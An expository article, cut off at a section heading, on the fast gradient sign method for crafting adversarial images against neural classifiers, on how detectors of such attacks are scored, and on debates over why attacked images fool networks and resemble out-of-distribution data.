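# Detecting fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adversarial examples with uncertainty-based features

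## Adversarial examples and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. In the standard example, a neural network labels a photograph "panda" and an altered copy "gibbon", though the two look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produces such changes quickly by shifting every pixel by the same small amount in a single step.

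One response to adversarial examples is to build a detector, a second decision rule that flags an input as attacked, whatever class the classifier gives it. Many detectors assume that the classifier will be unusually uncertain about attacked images and that these images will lie unusually far from its training images. Researchers have tested both assumptions extensively, but the results are easy to misread without some background on what a classifier computes and how a detector is scored.

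### What the classifier computes

A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. An image classifier is a function F that takes this list, x, and returns one probability for each class. A classifier of handwritten digits returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, and its predicted label is the digit with the highest probability.

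The function consists of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and applies some simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for an image are that image's features. The last layer before the output gives one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

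pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 raises the first probability to 94%. This steepness makes it hard to read the winning probability as confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average winning probability of 91%. The obvious detector, which flags inputs with a low winning probability, therefore relies on a number that can be high even for noise.

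A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is for an image whose correct label is known. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

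The same calculus applies when the weights are fixed and the image varies. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker with access to the network can use this gradient to choose which way to change each pixel, and FGSM uses only the signs.

### What counts as a small change

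Defining an adversarial example requires a way to measure how "slightly" an input has been changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common measures. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

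The max norm and the L2 norm can rank two changes differently. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. The first change is therefore smaller by the max norm but larger by L2, and it looks like a faint haze, while the second looks like a dot. FGSM limits the max norm of the change to a value written ε. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses a typical recent setting of 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Much smaller changes can be enough. Carlini and Wagner made a large photo classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. They also warn that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

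An image x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to a real image x under the chosen norm and the classifier gives it the wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give.

FGSM is one of several attacks that recur in detection experiments, and the others differ mainly in how patiently they search.

- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small FGSM steps while staying within ε of the original; the variant BIM-a stops at the first misclassification, and BIM-b carries on well past it.
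- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a small number of pixels heavily, choosing at each round the pair that does most to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that carries the image over the nearest boundary between two classes, with no guarantee of finding the true minimum.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W, or "Opt" in some papers) runs a slow optimisation that keeps the change small while penalising any failure to fool the classifier.

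FGSM is the crudest of these attacks. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) attacked a 34-layer network that classified 93.67% of clean test images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 23.98%, while BIM, DeepFool and C&W each reduced it to below 0.5%. FGSM is nonetheless still used as a test case. *AdvScan* (2026), a study of detection based on a chip's power consumption, includes it alongside C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack closely related to BIM.

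### The image sets, and data from elsewhere

Four public image collections carry nearly all of the older experiments and many of the new ones.

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images, tiny ones, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 is the same size with 100 classes, and harder.
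- SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from photographed house numbers.

Researchers also pair these datasets to get out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. An easy way to do this is to train a network on CIFAR-10 and then show it SVHN. The network has no class for a house number, but softmax makes its probabilities for cats, trucks and the other classes sum to 100% anyway. Unlike an OOD image, an adversarial image has been deliberately altered to cause an error. It started as an ordinary test image and still has a correct label, which a person can supply, whereas often none of the available labels is right for an OOD image. Even so, many detectors for adversarial images borrow from OOD detection, on the theory that the attack pushes an image away from the training data.

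### Repairing the classifier or adding a detector

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) divides defences into two kinds. One kind tries to make the classifier robust, so that it labels the attacked panda correctly. Adversarial training does this by including attacked images in training. Defensive distillation retrains the network on the softened outputs of a first copy. It cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later wrote new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

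A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and only has to flag adversarial inputs, without finding their correct labels. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a function that takes the input, the network's processing of it and the output, and returns a single score. If the score reaches a threshold T, the detector flags the input. Someone still has to decide what to do with flagged images, and a detector that flags too many is useless.

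Feinman and colleagues counted both clean and noisy images as the class that the detector should pass. For each attack, they made an equal number of noisy images by adding random changes of matching size. For FGSM and BIM, these changes were Gaussian noise, scaled so that its average L2 norm equalled the attack's. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) followed the same procedure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, explaining that a network should tolerate random noise, so noise shouldn't trigger the detector.

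The controls also help identify a detector that responds only to graininess. Such a detector would separate FGSM images from clean ones very well without having learned anything about attacks. On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues' network correctly classified 98.7% of clean images, 97.2% of noisy ones and 5.87% of FGSM images. The errors come from the direction of the change, since its size alone has very little effect. *RAID* (2025) reports a similar result for models that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. An attack reduced their ranking performance by 64.8–86.8%, while Gaussian noise with the same max norm reduced it by 9.8–15.9%.

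However, the noise treated as harmless can still cause errors. On SVHN, the noise used by Feinman and colleagues cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%, so it misclassified some noisy images without any attack. Flagging those images would help a user, but the scoring counts each such flag as a false alarm.

### From scores to a grade

A detector's results depend on where its user sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff at every possible threshold by plotting the share of attacked images flagged against the share of unattacked images flagged. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. Following Hendrycks and Gimpel's interpretation, the AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random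 unattacked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Say three attacked images have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean images have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The 0.9 and the 0.7 each beat all three clean scores. The 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 and loses to 0.6. The attacked image wins eight pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

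The area under the curve is also 8/9. With the threshold just above 0.6, the detector flags two of the three attacked images and no clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches the third but causes one false alarm. The curve's height is therefore 2/3 until the false-alarm rate reaches 1/3, and 1 from there on, so the area is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 8/9.

Swapping the two groups' scores changes the AUROC to 1/9, or 11%. The score still separates the groups well, but it ranks attacked images as safer than clean ones. Ma and colleagues saw this in practice with a detector trained on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, which used how much the classifier's answers vary when random units are switched off. Its AUROC was 70.53% on FGSM but 2.65% on BIM-b. Reversing the score would raise the BIM-b result to 97.35% but lower the FGSM result to 29.47%, and a user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't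 tell whether to reverse it.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A stricter measure is the detection rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of abnormal images the detector flags when its threshold lets 95% of clean images pass. The two measures can differ widely. Lee and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect SVHN images, which show house numbers, by their low highest class probability. The AUROC was 89.88%, but the detection rate at 5% false alarms was only 32.47%.

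Papers name these rates differently because authors disagree about which group is "positive". In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the true positive rate is the share of adversarial images flagged. Lee and colleagues treat clean images as positive, so their tables list the detection rate at 5% false alarms as "TNR at 95% TPR". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports the complement of the detection rate, the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector misses. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, AUROC doesn't depend on which group is positive, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

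AUROC and the detection rate do not depend on how common attacks are, which matters a great deal to anyone using the detector. Experiments tend to use similar numbers of attacked and clean images. Suppose instead that 10 images in 10,000 are attacked, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9 attacked images and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

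## How the fast gradient sign method makes an adversarial example

An attacker using FGSM wants to raise the classifier's loss on an image as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. The best change is hard to find because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that function with a linear approximation, for which the best change is easy to find.

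### The best step on a linearised loss

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. Write g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, ∇x J(θ, x, y). If the attacker adds a small change η to the image, the new loss is roughly

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker can't affect J(θ, x, y), the loss on the original image. Each of the other terms involves only one pixel, and the max-norm limit also applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. Doing this for every pixel gives the FGSM formula:

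x* = x + ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient of the loss is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.1. FGSM brightens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, for a predicted rise of 0.092 in the loss. The third pixel moves as far as the first, even though it has a fortieth of the effect, because the max norm limits each pixel's change separately. Under an L2 limit, the best step would instead be proportional to the gradient, and nearly all of the change would go into the first pixel.

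The attacker first runs the image through the network, which is called the forward pass, and computes the loss from the output and the correct label. Backpropagation, which training uses to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then works back through the layers to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the network switches units off at random, as with dropout, the gradient also depends on which units are on. The attacker takes the sign of each entry in the pixel gradient, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image.

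Some pixel values may now fall outside the valid range, so the last step is to clip them back into it. *Case Study* (2017), which perturbs photographs of retinas using the raw gradient instead of its sign, sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Clipping can weaken the attack, because a black pixel that should get darker stays the same.

### A worked example

The approximation is unnecessary for logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers. It computes a single logit, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, which is exactly linear in the pixels, and converts it into the probability of class 1 with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the image belongs to class 1, the loss rises as z falls, so the attacker needs to make z as low as possible. FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. Before clipping, this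 lowers z by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, the largest decrease possible within the limit.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the logit is +2, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. With ε = 0.1, the change to each pixel lowers the logit by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 784 changes together lower it by 3.92, to −1.92. The probability falls to 0.13 and the predicted label flips.

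If random noise instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, independently and with equal probability, each pixel still shifts the logit by 0.005, but the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so flipping the label would require a sum more than 14 standard deviations from zero. The random noise and the FGSM perturbation both have a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of ε√n = 2.8, and they differ only in the signs of their pixel changes.

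The example assumes that every pixel can change by the full step without being clipped. However, most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white. If clipping cancelled the step for half the pixels, the logit would fall by only 1.96, to +0.04, and the classifier would still choose the right label.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) provides a check on the claim that FGSM is exact for linear models. It tests classifiers that predict from census records whether someone earns over $50,000, with an attack that may alter six numerical fields such as age and working hours. At ε = 0.3 standard deviations, FGSM cut logistic regression's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) from 76.45% to 64.12%. Ten steps of PGD gave the same result, because the signs of the gradient never change in a linear model and so every PGD step moves in the same direction until it reaches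 the limit. On a small network with one hidden layer, balanced accuracy was 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD.

The two attacks can differ more on larger networks. The gradient describes the loss only at the starting image, because changing the pixels switches hidden units on and off, which changes the gradient. FGSM takes its full step using only that first gradient.

### What the 2014 experiments found

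Goodfellow and colleagues first showed that a single gradient computation is often enough to fool a classifier. Their logistic regression model for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, with the same ε, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM images with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images with ε = 0.1.

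An ε of 0.25 is a large change, a quarter of the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people can still read the attacked digits easily. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with an ε on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack on the panda photograph used an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an image file.

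The confidence figures are a problem for any detector that looks for a low winning probability. One model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, did behave as such a detector would need. It responds to an image according to how close the image is to a stored centre. It got 55.4% of the FGSM digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and attempts to build deep networks with similar properties resulted in high training error.

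Averaging several networks gave very little protection against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used only one member's gradient. An image built to fool one network therefore usually fooled the ensemble too.

Training on FGSM images reduced errors on such images much more than training on random noise did. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, which they kept regenerating as the weights changed. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. They trained another network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and its error rate on FGSM images was 86.2%. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights,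 so training on it does little to make the network resist changes that do line up with them.

### Is linearity the cause?

To explain these results, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear behavior that makes networks easier to train also makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM can shift its output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels even when ε, the limit on each pixel's change, stays fixed, so an image with enough pixels should be easy to attack. As evidence, they moved a digit image along its FGSM direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

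In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the original output grows with the number of pixels too. If the worked example had four times as many pixels with similar values and weights, the attack would shift the logit by 15.68 instead of 3.92. But the logit it has to overcome would be 8 instead of 2 (if the constant b is zero), so the attack would gain nothing. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

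I think the objection refutes the claim that more pixels make a classifier easier to fool, but not the comparison with random noise. In the enlarged example, the effect of random noise only doubles, from 0.14 to 0.28, so a directed change has 56 times the effect of a typical random one, up from 28 times.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Changing a black image along the classifier's gradient turns the right half grey and then white, and a person would agree that the class has changed. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and a large number of inputs aren't enough to produce adversarial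 examples.

Their own explanation is that the boundary between classes can lie very close to the images. Images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary can bring it very close to them while leaving nearly all of their labels unchanged. In one calculation, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the data. A classifier can therefore score well on a test set even though a small step in an unusual direction would fool it.

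Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is exactly linear within small regions of pixel space, and its slope changes from one region to the next. They wrote an algorithm that finds every region along the line between two images. The lines between images and their FGSM copies crossed many regions, whereas each pair would lie in the same region if the linear explanation were literally true. For normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random line, although the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the images.

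Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients in later regions along the FGSM line by more than 250% on average. Crossing many regions would be harmless if they all had about the same slope. They also found that the line crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites work in which forcing a network to be more linear made it more robust. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

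Some evidence does support local linearity. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) defends the assumption with plots of the area around random CIFAR-10 images, in which the class boundaries look roughly straight. However, each plot shows only two directions, and a boundary can look straight even if the slope of the loss varies greatly on the way to it. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples even in fully connected networks with random weights, which it describes as compatible with approximate linearity.

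FGSM can work even when the loss is not close to linear along the whole step. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so a step raises the loss as long as enough of those signs stay correct over enough of the step. The linear approximation is therefore useful for finding a direction that raises the loss, but unreliable for choosing how far to move in that direction.

### One step against many

BIM deals with this by recomputing the gradient after each small step:

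x*ᵢ = clip(x*ᵢ₋₁ + α sign(∇x J(θ, x*ᵢ₋₁, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the clipping enforces both the ε limit and the valid pixel range. PGD uses the same update but starts from a random point near the image. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers often treat the two methods as identical.

Feinman and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They measured how much each attack changed the images and how often the classifier still classified them correctly.

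| Dataset | FGSM: L2 length | FGSM: accuracy | BIM-a: L2 length | BIM-a: accuracy | BIM-b: L2 length | BIM-b: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.22 | 5.87% | 2.62 | 0.00% | 5.37 | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 7.03% | 0.48 | 0.57% | 2.14 | 0.57% |
| SVHN | 7.08 | 3.29% | 0.83 | 0.00% | 6.56 | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, BIM-a's changes were on average less than a fifth as long as FGSM's, and they fooled the classifier more often. FGSM therefore overshoots on most images. In the worked example, any ε above 0.051 would have flipped the label. BIM-a would have stopped just past the boundary, but FGSM's step of 0.1 was nearly twice as large as necessary.

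Overshooting doesn't always fool the classifier, which still correctly labelled 7.03% of the CIFAR-10 images after the FGSM step. For these images, the direction that looked best at the start became less effective further along, and FGSM couldn't correct it because it takes only one step. BIM-b takes more steps, but its total changes were smaller than FGSM's on all three datasets, partly because a pixel can reverse direction when its gradient changes sign. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε unless clipping stops it or its gradient is zero.

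Making the single step larger does little to strengthen the attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that FGSM's error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Newer results show a similar gap between one step and many. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, with ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. That ε is about three times the usual 8/255, so the result is weak evidence about subtle attacks, but the two attacks can still be compared because both had the same limit.

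BIM-a also leaves images just across a class boundary, while FGSM may leave them far beyond it, close to it or still on the correct side. A detector trained on FGSM images learns from this mixture, which affects how well it recognises BIM images.

### What FGSM is used for in 2025 and 2026

FGSM is still used mainly because it takes little compute. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that it needs about one forward and one backward pass, calls it the most widely used adversarial evaluation method, and includes it as one part of a security test. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a new detector on FGSM (ε = 8/255) and six other attacks.

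Researchers who want a strong attack usually choose an iterative one. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes FGSM as a foundation for adversarial testing but generates its main attacks with PGD, an iterative method. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses the iterated form of FGSM to attack four open vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, so its results don't measure how well such models withstand a single step.

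FGSM is also used in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial images throughout. PGD is slow for this because each image takes several passes through the network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the two attacks for fine-tuning pretrained models. FGSM was roughly four times as fast as seven-step PGD, with only slightly lower robustness. For one image model, robustness was 0.11 percentage points lower and accuracy on clean images was 1.54 points higher.

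The single step does worse when training starts from scratch. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
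| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 79.72% | 49.89% | 2,647 s |
| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

The improved single-step methods come close to the best PGD result in well under half the time. Plain FGSM training is the fastest in the table but lags on both kinds of accuracy. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes the weakness of such training to the single step, which doesn't find effective enough attacks.

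Single-step training can also fail outright. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while its accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. The network has learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Starting each FGSM step from a random point can prevent this. Pan and Yao also saved the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a collapse late in training might not appear in their table.

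Good accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust, especially if the network was trained on FGSM images. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* trains its hardened models on FGSM images and also uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test. A model with catastrophic overfitting could pass that test and still fail against PGD.

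## Why an attacked input can resemble out-of-distribution data

Nothing in the FGSM formula keeps the result looking like a natural image. Many detectors rely on the theory that the attack therefore pushes an image away from the training data.

### The manifold argument

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of cats differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and colour. Researchers therefore think of natural images as lying close to a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate that each CIFAR-10 class has only about 20 dimensions.

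FGSM can change all 3,072 numbers in an image. Ma and colleagues point out that an attack that can change so many values will very likely push the image off the manifold while leaving it very close. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, a step in a random direction has on average 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its squared length along the manifold, so nearly all of the step points away from it. FGSM takes its direction from the classifier's gradient rather than at random, but that gradient need not follow the directions in which natural images vary.

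In images of handwritten characters, some background pixels are always black. FGSM brightens such a pixel by ε whenever that would raise the loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, note that an image with altered background pixels has zero probability under the data distribution.

An image can leave the manifold and still be close to a real image, just as a point a millimetre above a sheet of paper is close to the sheet without being on it. Stutz and colleagues measured this gap using synthetic letters, which they made by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. Because they controlled this process, they could search for the closest image to each attacked letter that it could produce from the same character and font. For almost every attacked letter, this was the original image. The distance to the manifold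 was therefore about the size of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the letters almost at right angles to the manifold. They used an iterative attack with ε = 0.3, but FGSM limits the perturbation in the same way and does nothing to keep the image closer to the manifold.

Photographs are harder to test because nobody knows the process that generates them. One substitute for that process is a diffusion model, which can clean an attacked image by adding noise and then removing it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the cleaned images were roughly four or five times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the attacked images were. Some of that distance may come from the noise the method adds, but the result shows that moving a photograph back towards natural images doesn't simply undo the attack.

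Training reduces the loss only on the training images. The network still labels inputs away from them, but nothing has checked those labels. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class by the same measure. The high figure partly reflects the random starting points, but it also means that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies within reach of almost any noise image. Across 18 networks, those whose high-confidence images varied in fewer dimensions tended to resist attacks better, although even for the most robust networks, these images varied in far more dimensions than natural images do.

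Harmless random noise also moves images off the manifold, so leaving it isn't enough to cause an error. The manifold argument explains why misclassified inputs can exist close to natural images, for instance because of the tilted decision boundaries described by Tanay and Griffin. FGSM uses the gradient to find these inputs.

### Where an attacked image can land

Feinman and colleagues assumed that attacked images lie off the manifold. They distinguished three cases by where the images lie relative to the class that the classifier wrongly predicts, and these cases call for different scores.

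- **Far from the wrong class's region.** The image has crossed the decision boundary into a space with few training images of the predicted class. Kernel density, which measures how thickly those training images surround it in the last hidden layer, should be low.
- **Near the wrong class's region but far from the decision boundary.** Density can look normal, and the classifier has little reason to be uncertain. Feinman and colleagues expected this case to be very difficult to detect.
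- **Near both the wrong class's region and the decision boundary.** Density can again look normal, but switching off a few units may change the label, so the variance of the network's answers under dropout should be high.

When the density was computed after each step of the basic iterative method (BIM) on a few MNIST digits, it fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong class. The two densities usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed. This fits the idea that the attack moves an image out of one class's region and towards another's.

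They also explained why uncertainty can provide information that distance doesn't. In a one-dimensional regression example, two test points were equally far from their nearest training points, yet the model was much more uncertain about one of them. Distance to the data therefore doesn't determine uncertainty, even in a very simple model.

FGSM can produce any of these cases, because its fixed step overshoots the boundary by different amounts on different images.

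### A classifier that would be safe

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what a classifier would need for uncertainty to give complete protection against adversarial examples. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many weight settings that fit the training data. Mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, is high where these settings disagree.

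The first condition is that the model must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the class unchanged, such as a small shift of a digit. The second is that its uncertainty must rise fast enough as inputs move away from the training images and their transformed versions.

To prove this, suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 on every training image and variant. The output changes continuously, so the correct class keeps a probability above, say, 90% in a small ball around each of these images. Outside these balls, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed the entropy of a 90–10 split. Entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above 90% there. The model therefore never gives a wrong label a probability above 90%.

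Gal and Smith count an error as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. Their theorem therefore allows wrong labels as long as the model is uncertain enough for a detector to flag them. The first condition rules out a useless model that is safe only because it rejects everything except its training images. But the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that a model meeting both conditions exists.

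#### Images with a known density

To test these ideas, they needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and decodes them back into an image, to represent each MNIST image with two numbers. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each point and added the bumps to get a known density. They then decoded 5,000 samples from this density to make a training set.

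They then attacked an ordinary network with gradient steps like those in FGSM. The density of the images fell on average as they became adversarial. In the targeted attack, it was already low while the images still resembled the originals. This supports the claim that attacked images lie off the manifold, but random noise would presumably lower the density too.

To measure uncertainty, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to sample the weights of a Bayesian network. They decoded a grid of points covering the two-number space and found that mutual information was strongly correlated with density, and that uncertainty was higher where images were less probable. The grid contained no attacked images, so they tested the effect of an attack separately, using a stronger iterative method and noise of the same maximum size.

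| Network | Largest pixel change | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian (HMC) | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Bayesian (HMC) | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The attack did only slightly more damage to the Bayesian network than noise did, and the network became less certain as the perturbation grew. By contrast, at the larger perturbation size, the ordinary network misclassified nearly every attacked image and was more confident about those images than about noisy ones. However, noise changed the Bayesian network's labels much more often than the ordinary network's. The Bayesian network's entropy was also nearly as high under noise as under attack, which would make noisy and attacked images hard to separate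 by entropy alone.

#### What real networks lack

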